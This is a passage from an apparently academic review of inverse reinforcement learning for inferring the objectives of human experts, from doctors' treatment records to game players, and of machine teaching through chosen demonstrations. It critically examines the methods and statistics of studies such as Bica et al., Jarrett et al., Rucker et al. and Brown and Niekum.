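Muelling and colleagues could arrange the matches they learned from and ask their expert to stop trying to win. Nobody may ask a doctor to treat patients badly or at random to provide a comparison with good treatment, so the analyst has only a hospital's records of what doctors did.

These records are also hard to interpret because doctors choose treatments partly by how a patient has been doing, so treated patients differ from untreated ones before treatment starts. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to patients whose tumours have been growing for months, and these patients tend to feel worse whatever the doctor does. A simple comparison of treated and untreated patients will then make the drug look harmful.

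A record also usually doesn't contain what the doctor thought. A doctor who withholds an antibiotic from a coughing child may worry about antibiotic resistance, or may underestimate how ill the child is. In *Risk assessment and antibiotic prescribing decisions in children*, 252 British general practitioners (GPs) each judged four written cases and underestimated the risk of a hospital stay in 46% of their answers.

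The two main attempts to infer doctors' objectives despite all this come from overlapping teams around Mihaela van der Schaar at Cambridge.

### From predicted outcomes to weights

Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, describe a doctor's objective as a set of weights on what would happen to the patient under each possible treatment. Statisticians call such what-if outcomes counterfactuals, because at most one of them comes about. The reward for a treatment is

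reward = w₁ × (predicted outcome 1) + w₂ × (predicted outcome 2) + …

where the predictions depend on the treatment and on the patient's whole history of measurements and earlier treatments.

In a simple example, a patient's tumour size and side effects each range from 0 to 1. If the doctor treats, the model predicts a tumour size of 0.3 and side effects of 0.4. If the doctor waits, it predicts 0.5 and 0.2. With weights of −0.7 on tumour size and −0.3 on side effects, treating scores −0.33 and waiting −0.41, so the doctor treats. With the weights swapped, treating scores −0.37 and waiting −0.29, so the doctor waits.

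If this doctor looks only one step ahead, the decision to treat shows that the doctor gives more weight to the tumour than to side effects, but not how much more. Suppose treatment would shrink another patient's tumour by only 0.1, for the same rise of 0.2 in side effects, and the doctor waits. The tumour's weight must then be less than twice that of side effects.

Errors in predicting a drug's effect can cause errors in inferring the doctor's priorities. If the model had wrongly predicted a shrinkage of 0.1 for the original patient too, the decision to treat would have implied that the tumour counts for more than twice as much to the doctor.

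The full method accounts for outcomes many steps ahead. Bica and colleagues first train a neural network to predict a patient's next measurements from the history and the treatment. The network summarises the history in a form that doesn't reveal which treatment the patient received, which corrects for doctors treating some kinds of patient more than others. They then search for the weights with a version of Abbeel and Ng's procedure, using the predicted outcomes as features and the network in place of real patients. They calculate the totals for a candidate policy by adding the predicted outcome of each treatment to γ times the total from the predicted next history onwards.

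The predictions require the most demanding assumption, which is that the record contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. They also require that the doctor has some chance of picking each treatment, whatever the patient's history.

Bica and colleagues first tried the method on 10,000 simulated patients, treated by a simulated doctor who gave weights of −0.3 to the tumour and −0.7 to side effects. Over ten runs, the full method came closest to these weights. A version that used the history without correcting for the doctor's selection of patients ranked the two weights correctly, but its estimates varied more between runs. A version that used only the latest measurements failed to recover the weights. The three versions agreed with the doctor's choices 82%, 78% and 63% of the time, so most of the gain came from using the history. The simulation favoured that result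 because the patients' condition depended on the previous five time steps. The doctor's objective also had exactly the form that the method is designed to recover.

They then analysed data on 6,631 patients who had received antibiotics in intensive care, taken from the public MIMIC-III database. Body temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count. These weights fit medical guidelines, because fever and a high white cell count are warning signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The learned policy matched the doctors' decisions 83.4% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the version without the correction.

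This is reassuring, but doctors care about fever here mainly as evidence of an infection, which is what they want to cure. The model can only represent temperature as an outcome the doctor wants to change. If doctors only wanted to lower the temperature, paracetamol would often be enough. The weights therefore give a fair account of what the decision depends on, but not of what the doctor is trying to achieve. The data also leave out patients who never received antibiotics, so they are weak evidence about when doctors decide not to prescribe any.

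### Telling priorities from biases

Clinical uses of inverse reinforcement learning are often criticised for assuming that the recorded decisions are optimal. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* made this point in 2020, and *Smart Imitator* repeated it in 2025. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) addresses this problem by letting the analyst choose which parts of a person's decision making to fix and which to infer. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fixes everything except the reward, whereas the paper's main example fixes what the doctor ought to want and infers how far the doctor is from pursuing it rationally.

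The doctor in this model does not know the patient's true condition, and holds a probability for each possibility that changes after every test. The doctor maximises expected reward minus three penalties:

α × (departure from default choices) + β × (departure from a neutral view of the disease and the tests) + η × (surprise at changes in belief).

Relative entropy measures the size of each. Jarrett and colleagues call 1/α flexibility, 1/β optimism and 1/η adaptivity.

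The higher the flexibility α, the less reliably the doctor picks the better action. The probability of an action is proportional to its default probability times exp(value/α). If two actions are equally likely by default and differ in value by 1, a doctor with α = 0.5 picks the better one 88% of the time, and a doctor with α = 10 picks it 52% of the time.

Optimism distorts what the doctor believes about the world. Suppose the future is better by 1 under one account of how the disease and the tests behave than under another. A doctor with β = 1.25 gives the better account odds over the other that are 2.2 times what the evidence warrants. A very large β leaves beliefs neutral, and a negative β makes the doctor pessimistic.

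Adaptivity concerns the doctor's tolerance for surprise. A doctor with low adaptivity avoids large changes of mind, and so tends to stop testing early.

In a simulation, two doctors stop testing at the same point for different reasons. Half the patients are ill, and each test is right 70% of the time. A correct diagnosis adds 10 points, a wrong one subtracts 36, and each test subtracts 1. Two positive tests raise the probability of illness to 84%, and a third raises it to 93%. An unbiased doctor waits for the third positive result. An optimistic doctor stops after two because he overestimates the tests' accuracy. A doctor with low adaptivity also stops after two, though she interprets the tests correctly.

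Jarrett and colleagues ran ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on both doctors. The inferred ratio of the loss from a wrong diagnosis to the gain from a right one was −2.7 for the optimist and −2.6 for the other doctor, but the true ratio was −3.6 for both. Both doctors therefore appeared to care too little about mistakes, although they cared the right amount. The new method distinguished the two biases.

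It could do so because Jarrett and colleagues gave it the true reward. For a real doctor, the analyst has to supply one, and different combinations of reward and bias can explain the same behaviour, so a doctor who looks optimistic under one reward may look neutral under another.

The real data came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, which followed 1,737 patients with visits every six months. The decision was whether to order an MRI scan. Jarrett and colleagues set the penalty for a scan at 1 and the reward for being more than 90% certain of the patient's condition at 2.5. For each β, the last column below shows how much more credence, in relative terms, a doctor would give to one account of the world than to another that is worse by 1.

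| Patients | β | Extra credence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.86 | 30% |
| With the ApoE4 genetic risk factor | 601.74 | 0.17% |
| Women | 920.70 | 0.11% |
| Over 75 | 2,265.30 | 0.04% |

Jarrett and colleagues conclude that clinicians are less optimistic about patients from groups at higher risk, and least of all about the over-75s. But the last three rows are effectively neutral, so their order means very little. The first row is also puzzling, because the three groups cover much of the sample. Either clinicians were very optimistic about younger men without the gene, or the estimates are unstable. The values are reported without margins of error, so it is hard to tell which.

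### What clinicians thought of the results

Clinicians have seldom judged inferred objectives. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing this, with a small survey. The paper uses the same dementia data to describe doctors by the beliefs at which they would order a scan. Nine clinicians from four countries compared this description with an inferred reward function, and seven preferred the description. All nine preferred a chart of the doctor's changing beliefs to a plain list of tests and results.

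Each survey question stated a hypothesis and asked which picture expressed it best, so the answers measured how clear the pictures were, not whether the hypothesis was true. One clinician chose the belief chart despite calling the hypothesis false. This clinician explained that guidelines recommend MRI to rule out other causes of a patient's difficulties, including ones that a surgeon could treat, whereas the chart implied that the scan had revealed the impairment.

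That comment undermines one of the study's main findings. Hüyük and colleagues estimated that 19% of the scans may have been unnecessary, because no likely result would have changed the doctor's beliefs much. But the model allows only three conditions: normal function, mild impairment and dementia, so a scan that usefully ruled out a brain tumour could still be counted as unnecessary.

### A summary, a reason or a standard

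Bica and colleagues do not assume that doctors compute anything like the weights inferred for them, Jarrett and colleagues offer an "as-if" interpretation, and Hüyük and colleagues do not claim to identify anyone's real intentions. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, made a stronger claim when they wrote of the reward functions that clinicians "have in mind". A good match with recorded treatment cannot support that claim, because doctors can prescribe the same drug for different reasons.

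The reasons doctors give for their choices look very different from a list of weights. In *GPs' reflections on prescribing addictive hypnotics to older people*, 11 Norwegian doctors explained why they prescribed sleeping pills against the guidelines. The themes included their confidence in their own practice, a patient-centred approach and the practice's rules. A model with weights on sleep and the risk of falls might predict these prescriptions quite well but leave out most of these themes.

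What doctors say they would do can differ from what they do. *Understanding general practitioners' prescribing choices to patients with chronic low back pain* asked doctors about hypothetical patients and called for studies of their actual choices for this reason. The best evidence would combine doctors' accounts with their actual choices, and some recent work has begun to collect it. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) uses records that contain both the oncologist's reasoning and the plan, and scores an AI system on each separately. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) draws on written accounts of patients' care.

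Treating inferred weights as a standard is riskier, because common practice can be bad. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) criticises work that treats a clinician's departure from the consensus as an error, and proposes that an AI system should instead learn from cases where a clinician overrides its recommendation. Bica and colleagues suggest that inferred weights could inform guidelines if analysts combined them with patient outcomes. That seems right, but they did not try it, and without outcomes the weights cannot show whether a doctor's priorities are good for patients.

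### Missing information, rules and many doctors

The assumption that the record contains everything relevant is almost certainly false in a hospital. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example in which doctors always give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest. If the database omits blood pressure, an analyst may conclude that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. Advice from colleagues can also go unrecorded. *Herding-like behaviour in medical decision making* reports an experiment in which 73.8% of GPs prescribed sleeping tablets when a specialist had recommended them, compared with 55.6% of those who had no such advice.

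Benac and colleagues measure how much information would have to be missing for the doctors to look optimal. They first fit one reward for all patients, then hold it fixed and add the smallest adjustments for each patient that let it explain most of the remaining choices. In a cancer simulator, the adjustments grew from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's state.

They also studied real treatment for low blood pressure in intensive care. With 14 clinical variables and the time, the shared reward matched 63% of decisions, and adjustments averaging 5.63 raised this to 89%. With the time alone, reaching 90% took adjustments of 13.66. Including the clinical variables cut the adjustments by more than half, but they were still substantial. The rise to 89% is not itself evidence of missing information, because the method fits up to 120 numbers per patient to that patient's own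 treatment. The method also cannot distinguish missing information from mistakes, because it assumes that the doctors were close to optimal.

Rules and shortages can also look like preferences. The prescribers and pharmacists interviewed for *Influences on prescribing in borderline personality disorder* said that constraints in the health system and patients' choices influence prescribing. *An ethnographic exploration of influences on prescribing in general practice* found that two highly ranked Scottish practices set policies for the whole practice as well as deciding case by case. If such a policy discourages a drug, every doctor in the practice will seem to dislike that drug.

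This does little harm in a summary of current practice, although the summary will become inaccurate when the rule changes. It is better to put the rule in the model, as Menner and colleagues did with the limit on their motor. In Jarrett and colleagues' model, an analyst can do this by setting the default choices to a clinical guideline and letting α measure how readily a doctor departs from it. In the dementia study, however, Jarrett and colleagues made all actions equally likely by default. Research studies usually fix a timetable for scans, so some of the inferred optimism may come from the study's protocol.

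The remaining objection is that hospital databases mix the decisions of many doctors. Suppose half the doctors in a hospital give the tumour a weight of −0.7 and side effects a weight of −0.3, and the other half swap these weights. Half would treat the patient in the earlier example and half would wait. Fitting a single reward to all their decisions would give equal weights and a lot of noise, which describes an undecided doctor, although every doctor is sure. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) points out that even one doctor's aims may change as the patient gets better or worse. Bica and colleagues list their fixed weights as a limitation.

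Pooled weights can still be useful for comparing one hospital with another. If the records identify the doctors, an analyst can fit separate weights for each, and some algorithms can sort unnamed records into groups with different rewards. But the blood pressure example applies here too. If one doctor happens to see most of the patients with low blood pressure, and the database doesn't record blood pressure, she will appear to prefer treatment A more than her colleagues do.

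## Teaching a game with rewards inferred from another player

In *Reward Shaping For Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rucker, Watson and colleagues (2020) used a short computer game to test whether giving learners an inferred objective would help them. Neither Muelling and colleagues nor the researchers who studied doctors tested this. Rucker's team inferred rewards from one person's play, used them to set the points that other people saw, and checked whether those people played differently. In an earlier account of the work, *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human Performance Enhancing Feedback*, Rucker (2018) hoped that inferred rewards could help with problems beyond games, such as managing chronic illness.

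### The game

A game lasts 15 seconds. Targets appear at random places, about five a second, and each disappears after one second. Players touch them by moving the cursor over them. Nobody can reach them all, so a good player has to move fast, keep control of the cursor and choose a sensible route.

Each participant played twice. In the first game every target was worth one point. Before the second, participants read that points might now vary and that fuller targets were worth more, with an empty target worth nothing and a full one worth two points. In fact, the control group's targets stayed at one point. For four other groups, an inferred reward set the value of each target and updated it 30 times a second. The researchers told everyone to earn as many points as possible. They measured success by the number of targets touched, but never told the players this.

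This measure gives the control group an advantage. Its players get one point per touch, so earning more points means touching more targets, whereas a player in another group may earn more by skipping targets worth few points. A computer that learned to play for each set of points also touched the most targets when it used the control group's points. For an ideal player, one point per touch therefore works better than any of the inferred rewards. An inferred reward can only help people who would not find good play by themselves, perhaps by drawing their attention to targets along an efficient route.

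### From a player to a reward

The researchers chose two men from 100 candidates as their experts. The high performer touched 64 and 58 targets in his two games, and the low performer touched 20 and 21. The term "expert" applies only loosely to the low performer, whose reward was meant to lower other people's scores.

The reward depends on six features. The first records whether the cursor is touching no target at all. The other five describe a touch when there is one:

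- the third of the screen it falls in from left to right
- the third it falls in from top to bottom
- the cursor's speed, in eight levels
- its direction, in eight levels
- its acceleration, in six levels.

Together these allow 3 × 3 × 8 × 8 × 6 = 3,456 kinds of touch. The researchers considered features of the surrounding targets, such as the distance to the nearest one, but left them out because they wanted the players to do their own planning.

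A weighted sum of the six features could not represent a preference for fast touches in the centre and slow ones at the edge. Rucker and colleagues therefore extended Abbeel and Ng's feature matching with a kernel, a formula for how similar two touches are. Each kind of touch has a weight, and the reward for a touch is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by how similar the touch is to that kind. Touches that resemble the expert's therefore receive some reward even if he never made them.

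The method finds the weights by comparing the expert with a computer player. Ignoring similarity, suppose the expert makes 40 fast touches and 20 slow ones per game, while the computer's first attempt makes 10 of each. The differences are 30 and 10, so the first reward gives 30 for a fast touch and 10 for a slow one. Playing for this reward, the computer makes 70 fast touches and no slow ones. The method then finds the mixture of the two attempts closest to the expert. This mixture uses the second attempt in 46% of games and averages about 38 fast touches and 5 slow ones. The remaining differences are about 2 and 15, so the next reward strongly favours slow touches.

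With more rounds, the mixture gets closer to the expert's play, but the policy for any single reward need not. In the example, the first reward makes the computer favour fast touches too much, and the second makes it favour slow ones too much. A machine can use the mixture by picking one of its policies at random before each game. A person needs one set of points to play for, so the researchers kept the reward whose best policy came closest to the expert's play. The search starts from a random reward and ends at a different one each time, so they learned two rewards from each man. They named each reward with two letters, the first for the player (high or low performer) and the second for how many targets the computer touched when playing for that reward.

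| Reward | Player's average touches | Computer's touches |
|---|---|---|
| HH | 61 | 167 |
| HL | 61 | 10 |
| LH | 21 | 162 |
| LL | 21 | 7 |

Only about 75 targets appear in a game, so the computer's totals must count something other than separate targets, possibly every moment the cursor spends on one. Even so, the method used the same man's play to produce one reward that made a computer touch targets constantly and another that made it touch hardly any. This difference matters because the researchers wanted to influence the number of touches, though some of it may arise because the computer player could only approximate the best policy.

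### Making the reward readable

The reward applies to touching a target, but a player needs to see a target's value before touching it. The researchers therefore calculated what the reward would be if the cursor had already travelled in a straight line from its present position to the target. The researchers themselves found the raw values hard to interpret, so they changed the values in three ways.

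They first shifted the values so that touching nothing was worth zero. If touching nothing had a reward of 0.4 and three targets had rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the targets' new values would be −0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. The shift doesn't change which way of playing is best, because it subtracts the same amount at every moment of a game whose length is fixed.

Next they clipped the values. They raised negative values to zero, because people tend to overreact to losses, and lowered those above the 97th percentile to that level, because a few extreme values made all the other targets look empty. In the example, the target worth −0.3 becomes worth 0, so a player no longer loses anything by touching it. The researchers acknowledge that the best play for the clipped rewards no longer matches the expert's. Clipping matters most for the low performer's rewards, which were supposed to discourage touching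 but could no longer penalise it.

Finally, they smoothed the display so that targets would not flicker. At each update, the value on the screen moved 5/18 of the way towards the new value. A sudden change therefore took about a quarter of a second to appear almost fully, which is a long time for a target that lasts one second.

### Two experiments

The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The researchers excluded poor recordings and anyone who had played before or did not use a mouse, which left 1,078 players in the first experiment and 2,021 in the second. They filled the groups in batches in the first experiment, so people in different groups signed up at different times, but assigned players at random in the second.

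The table gives the average number of touches in the second game. The effect size is Cliff's d, the chance that a random player from the group beats a random control player, minus the chance of the reverse.

| Group | Touches, exp. 1 | d | p | Touches, exp. 2 | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 35.1 | 0.129 | .035 | 33.4 | 0.013 | .374 |
| HL | 33.6 | 0.075 | .088 | 33.7 | 0.014 | .365 |
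| LH | 33.0 | 0.033 | .724 | 35.1 | 0.075 | .034 |
| LL | 30.0 | −0.074 | .162 | 33.0 | −0.024 | .279 |
| Control | 31.9 | | | 33.1 | | |

In the first experiment, HH players touched about three more targets than the control group. The d was 0.129 (95% interval 0.009 to 0.244), which means that an HH player would beat a control player about 56% of the time, ignoring ties. In the second experiment, which had more than twice as many HH players, this difference almost disappeared. The significant result was instead for LH, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.154.

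Each experiment had one significant result, but the reward that produced it differed between the two. The p-values in the first experiment are corrected for testing two rewards from each man. Correcting for all four rewards would raise the .035 to about .07. The p-values in the second experiment are uncorrected, and correcting for four rewards would raise the .034 to about .14.

They had also changed their prediction for LH. In the first experiment they expected it to lower the number of touches, because it came from the low performer. When the LH group touched slightly more targets than the control group, they noticed that the computer also touched many targets when playing for LH, and they predicted an increase for the second experiment. It is reasonable to revise a prediction and test it on new people, but by the same reasoning they should have predicted a decrease for HL, since the computer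 touched fewer targets when playing for HL than the low performer did. They still predicted an increase. In a separate analysis of 3,060 players from the two experiments, Rucker and colleagues kept the original prediction for LH, so the same rise in the second experiment counts against that prediction (p = .969).

That analysis also reports scores from the first game, before anyone had seen an altered point. The table below shows each group's lead over the control group in each game.

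| Reward | Exp. 1, first game | Exp. 1, second game | Exp. 2, first game | Exp. 2, second game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 3.0 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| HL | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| LH | −0.4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| LL | −1.1 | −2.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The most serious problem with the study is that, in both cases, the group with the significant result was already ahead by about the same amount before the treatment began. The simplest explanation is that these groups happened to contain better players.

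The researchers tested for differences among the five groups in the first game, found none that were significant (p = .068 and .219), and concluded that this ruled the explanation out. However, a test of all five groups together can easily miss a gap between two of them. In the first experiment, a one-sided comparison of HH with the control group gives a p-value of about .02 in both games. The researchers avoided subtracting one score from the other because gain scores have known statistical problems, but they could have included the first score as a predictor of the second. How much of the effects would remain after this adjustment depends on how closely a player's two scores agree, which is probably quite closely for two 15-second games played in one sitting.

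Rucker and colleagues also pooled the two experiments, found that HH added 0.94 touches (standard error 0.55, p = .043), and accepted the hypothesis that a high performer's reward increases touches. But the standard errors they give for the separate experiments are 1.54 and 0.98, which combine to 0.83 under the usual formula and make the p-value about .13. Together, the experiments give very little reason to think that the inferred rewards improved anyone's play.

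### Whether players could follow the points

The results may have been weak partly because an inferred reward produces the desired behaviour only if the learner follows it rationally, an assumption the researchers state themselves. To do that, a person has to understand the reward and be able to act on it. The player had perhaps a second to notice a full target, decide whether to change course and reach it. The target's value depended partly on the cursor's movement, so it could change while the player was reacting, and nothing on the screen explained why.

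A simple check would be whether players touched full targets more often than empty ones within easy reach. If they did not, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the expert's objective was worth teaching. A second control group whose targets filled at random would also help. The first control group saw identical targets, so even a real improvement might have come from the variety and not from anything the expert knew.

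Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava (2024), in *Fostering human learning in sequential decision-making*, used feedback that is much easier to follow. Participants attempted the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. After each move, one group saw "good move +2" or "bad move −2", depending on whether the move had brought them closer to the goal. This feedback came from a computed solution rather than an expert. With 20 people in each group, the group that received feedback solved 91.5% of its puzzles within the move limit, while the group that did not solved 58%. A third group, which saw only an intermediate position to aim for, solved 52.5%, so a useful goal was not enough by itself.

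The two kinds of feedback also measure different things. The Tower of Hanoi feedback reflects the value function, so a player who always makes the move marked as good will reach the goal. In the target game, the points measure only the touch, and the player still has to plan a route. Gupta and colleagues compared several models of how people use feedback and concluded that their participants took it as a sign of long-term success. If players of the target game read the points the same way, they may have gone to the fullest target each time and taken a poor route as a result.

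### Better play and lasting learning

Even a clear rise in touches would not have shown that players had learned anything, because the researchers counted touches while the altered points were on the screen. To test for learning, they would have needed a third game with plain targets, which they did not run. They leave lasting effects to future work.

*Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021) reports an experiment in which 32 people gave demonstrations to a robot, some of them guided by a score for how useful each demonstration would be. The guided people gave better demonstrations, but there was "little retention" of the skill afterwards.

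The Tower of Hanoi results are more encouraging. After training with four disks, everyone tried a harder version with five disks and no feedback. People who had trained with feedback solved 41% of these puzzles, while those who had trained without it solved 28%. A third group, which had received both feedback and an intermediate goal, solved 54%. The p-value for the difference between 41% and 28% is .039, but the test seems to treat all the puzzles as independent even though each person attempted five, so the evidence is probably weaker than it looks.

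### Feedback for trainees

Nobody seems to have published a trial that gave trainee surgeons or drivers feedback based on an expert's inferred objective, and there is no obvious example from sport or rehabilitation either. In the closest work, *Fundamentals of Arthroscopic Surgery Training and beyond*, Ovinnikov, Beuret and colleagues (2024) propose using an inferred reward to score trainees as they work on a keyhole surgery simulator, with colour cues and suggested paths for the instrument. So far the researchers have only scored recorded runs.

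In one test, researchers learned a reward from a virtual agent and used it to score two experts and three novices steering a camera to a series of positions. The experts scored 0.73 and 0.72, and the novices 0.62, 0.52 and 0.37. This is the right order, but ranking the five people by the length of their runs, which the simulator already measures, gives the same order. The virtual agent had also learned from a scoring rule that the researchers wrote by hand, so the inferred reward may only have recovered that rule.

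Ovinnikov and colleagues also scored 100 recordings of surgeons examining a simulated abdomen, using a reward learned from the ten runs the simulator rated best. The scores correlated strongly with how far the camera travelled (between 0.73 and 0.82 in absolute value) but only weakly with how far it stayed from the surrounding anatomy (about 0.25). A trainee who followed this reward might learn to keep the camera's path short but not to keep the camera a safe distance from the anatomy. The researchers say it is still an open question how to validate learned rewards, and suggest having an independent expert assess the same runs.

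Other kinds of automated coaching have been tested on trainees. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025) describes a driving simulator that shares control with students and adjusts its help to their ability, and reports that they improved more than with practice alone. *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* describes a trial that randomly assigned 97 medical trainees to real-time feedback from an AI system, in-person teaching by an expert, or no real-time feedback. The trainees practised removing a simulated brain tumour five times and then performed a more realistic operation. The AI group had the best overall scores, although experts who did not know how each person had trained rated its technique about the same as that of the group taught in person (4.30 and 4.11). Researchers could test an inferred objective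 with the same design if the trainees did the final operation without feedback.

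## Choosing examples from which a learner can infer the objective

Rucker and colleagues turned an expert's inferred reward into points on a screen, and their players may not have been able to follow it. A teacher can instead show a learner well-chosen behaviour and let the learner infer the objective. Researchers call the problem of choosing these examples "machine teaching", whether the learner is a person or a computer. The teacher, who knows the objective and has a model of how the learner infers it, looks for the smallest set of demonstrations that leads the learner to the right behaviour.

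### Ruling out the wrong weights

Suppose a learner wants to know how a shopper values apples and pears. Let w₁ ≥ 0 be the value of an apple and w₂ ≥ 0 the value of a pear. The shopper chooses 2 apples and 1 pear over 1 apple and 2 pears. If the shopper chooses well, then 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ w₁ + 2w₂, so w₁ ≥ w₂, which means an apple is worth at least as much as a pear.

The shopper then chooses the same 2 apples and 1 pear over 1 apple and 4 pears. This means 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ w₁ + 4w₂, so w₁ ≥ 3w₂. Anyone who values an apple at three pears or more also values it at one pear or more, so this demonstration makes the earlier one redundant. A good teacher would therefore show only this harder choice.

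Neither choice puts an upper limit on the value of an apple. To set one, the teacher needs a case in which the shopper gives up an apple for more pears. If the shopper prefers 1 apple and 6 pears to 2 apples and 1 pear, then w₁ ≤ 5w₂. The learner now knows that an apple is worth between three and five pears. If the learner will only ever face these three offers, it doesn't need to narrow the range further, because every ratio inside it leads to the same choices.

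*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) extends this reasoning to Markov decision processes. Its algorithm uses Ng and Russell's test to list all the inequalities that the teacher's policy implies for the weights, then removes the redundant ones. For each inequality, it looks for weights that violate that inequality but satisfy all the others. If there are none, the inequality is redundant.

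The remaining problem is what computer scientists call set cover, which is to find the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every item on a list. The items are the inequalities the learner needs, and each demonstration is the set of those it establishes. One demonstration can establish several inequalities because it usually includes several choices.

Finding the smallest cover can take impossibly long, so Brown and Niekum use a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the demonstration that covers the most remaining inequalities. This is fast but doesn't always find the smallest cover. Suppose three demonstrations cover the inequalities {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4, 6}. The greedy algorithm takes the largest set first and then needs both of the others, although those two alone cover all six inequalities. Brown and Niekum give a guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.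 For greedy methods this normally means that a given number of demonstrations covers at least 63% as many inequalities as the best choice of that number. It doesn't guarantee that the full lesson is within a fixed percentage of the shortest possible length.

An earlier method, from *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012), picks the demonstrations that most reduce the volume of the region of possible weights. It estimates this volume by drawing random weights and counting how many are consistent with the demonstrations so far. When the region is small, the sample may miss it entirely, which makes the method stop too early. The method also stops too early if the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions from the same place, because the weights must then lie on a flat surface, which has zero volume even if it contains many possible weights.

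Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random grids with eight features. The older volume method, using ten million random weights, chose 8.5 actions to demonstrate on average and took almost three hours. A simulated learner then acted wrongly in 18.6% of the squares. The set cover method chose 17.2 actions in about a second, and the learner acted wrongly in 0.7% of the squares. The volume method chose fewer actions because it left out some that the learner needed.

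### How people choose what to show

Cakmak and Lopes also tested how well people choose demonstrations by asking 80 people to teach a simulated robot to cross a map. Participants clicked on a starting square and the web page drew the best path from there, so they chose only where to start. The most informative starting squares are those from which two routes are almost equally good. A path from a square next to the goal reveals very little, because nearly any objective would produce it.

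Half the participants read only an instruction to choose the most informative paths. The other half also read an explanation: show all the types of terrain, and choose places where the alternatives are also good options. In the table, uncertainty is the share of candidate weights that still fitted after the lesson.

| What the robot had to learn | Optimal lessons, no guidance | Optimal lessons, guidance | Uncertainty, no guidance | Uncertainty, guidance | Lowest possible |
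|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terrains cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Dark terrain costs ten times more | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| Both goals are worth the same | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| One goal is worth twice as much | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

Overall, 5 of 40 people taught optimally without guidance and 17 of 40 with it, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ .005). The evidence for each individual task is weaker. Uncertainty fell significantly only for the task with costly dark terrain, although the paper's text attributes this result to the task with two equal goals. Even with guidance, most people fell well short of the best lesson. Some assumed that the longest path was the most informative.

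A few sentences of advice therefore help somewhat, and a later experiment tried proper training. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025), 20 novices taught a robot arm by scoring its movements rather than by choosing or performing demonstrations. Each novice used a slider to score eight combinations of a position and a movement, and the robot learned from those scores. It needed at least eight because its value function has eight unknown numbers.

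All 20 then practised scoring movements towards a point. Ten of them saw a second bar showing the ideal score during practice, and the other ten did not. Before and after practice, everyone taught the robot to reach a point and to reach a line, although the practice covered only reaching a point.

According to the abstract, guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on the practised skill and 70% on the new one. These figures are how much the robot's trajectory error fell between the two tests in the guided group. This error is the average distance between the path the robot took after learning from a novice's scores and the path it would have taken after learning from ideal scores. The 89% fall is statistically significant (p = .013), but the 70% fall is not (p = .27), so the study doesn't establish that the robot learned the new skill any better.

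The novices' own scoring errors fell by 83% on the practised skill and 64% on the new one. This is better evidence that their learning carried over, but the p-values are implausibly small. For the practised skill, Sun and colleagues report 9.78 × 10⁻¹⁴ from a Wilcoxon test, which cannot give a value that low with ten people. The test presumably treated all 80 scores as independent. The two skills are also closely related, since both rewards penalise large movements in the same way and differ only in whether the robot should approach a point or a line.

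### Showing and doing

People do change their behaviour when they know that someone will learn from it. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), model this as a chain of two inferences. A learner who sees a path j works out how probable each reward R is, on the assumption that the demonstrator is simply doing the task. The teacher anticipates this and chooses paths with

probability of showing j ∝ (probability the learner gives to the true R after seeing j)^α,

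where a larger α means a more careful teacher.

For example, someone walking to the left-hand one of two doors can start by going left or straight ahead. Half the people heading for that door go left first, compared with a tenth of those heading for the other door. Half of each group go straight ahead first. If both doors are equally likely to begin with, a learner who sees the person go left is 83% sure that the goal is the left-hand door, and one who sees them go straight ahead is 50% sure. Someone who is just walking is equally likely to pick either route. Someone who is teaching goes left 62% of the time with α = 1 and 89% with α = 4.

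Ho and colleagues tested the model in two experiments with 60 people each. In one, participants moved to one of three goals on a grid, and the model predicted that teachers would take a more revealing route to two of them. Those showing a partner the reward's location took that route on 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those just collecting the reward. In the other experiment, some coloured tiles were safe and others deducted points. Participants who were teaching walked over more kinds of safe tile and sometimes went back and forth between them. They revisited a square 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those just doing the task.

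A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm came closer to the true rewards when it learned from people who were teaching than from people who were just doing the task. It did so even though it assumes efficient behaviour and some teachers went in circles, which is an inefficient way to reach the goal. Ho and colleagues did not test whether human learners benefit in the same way.

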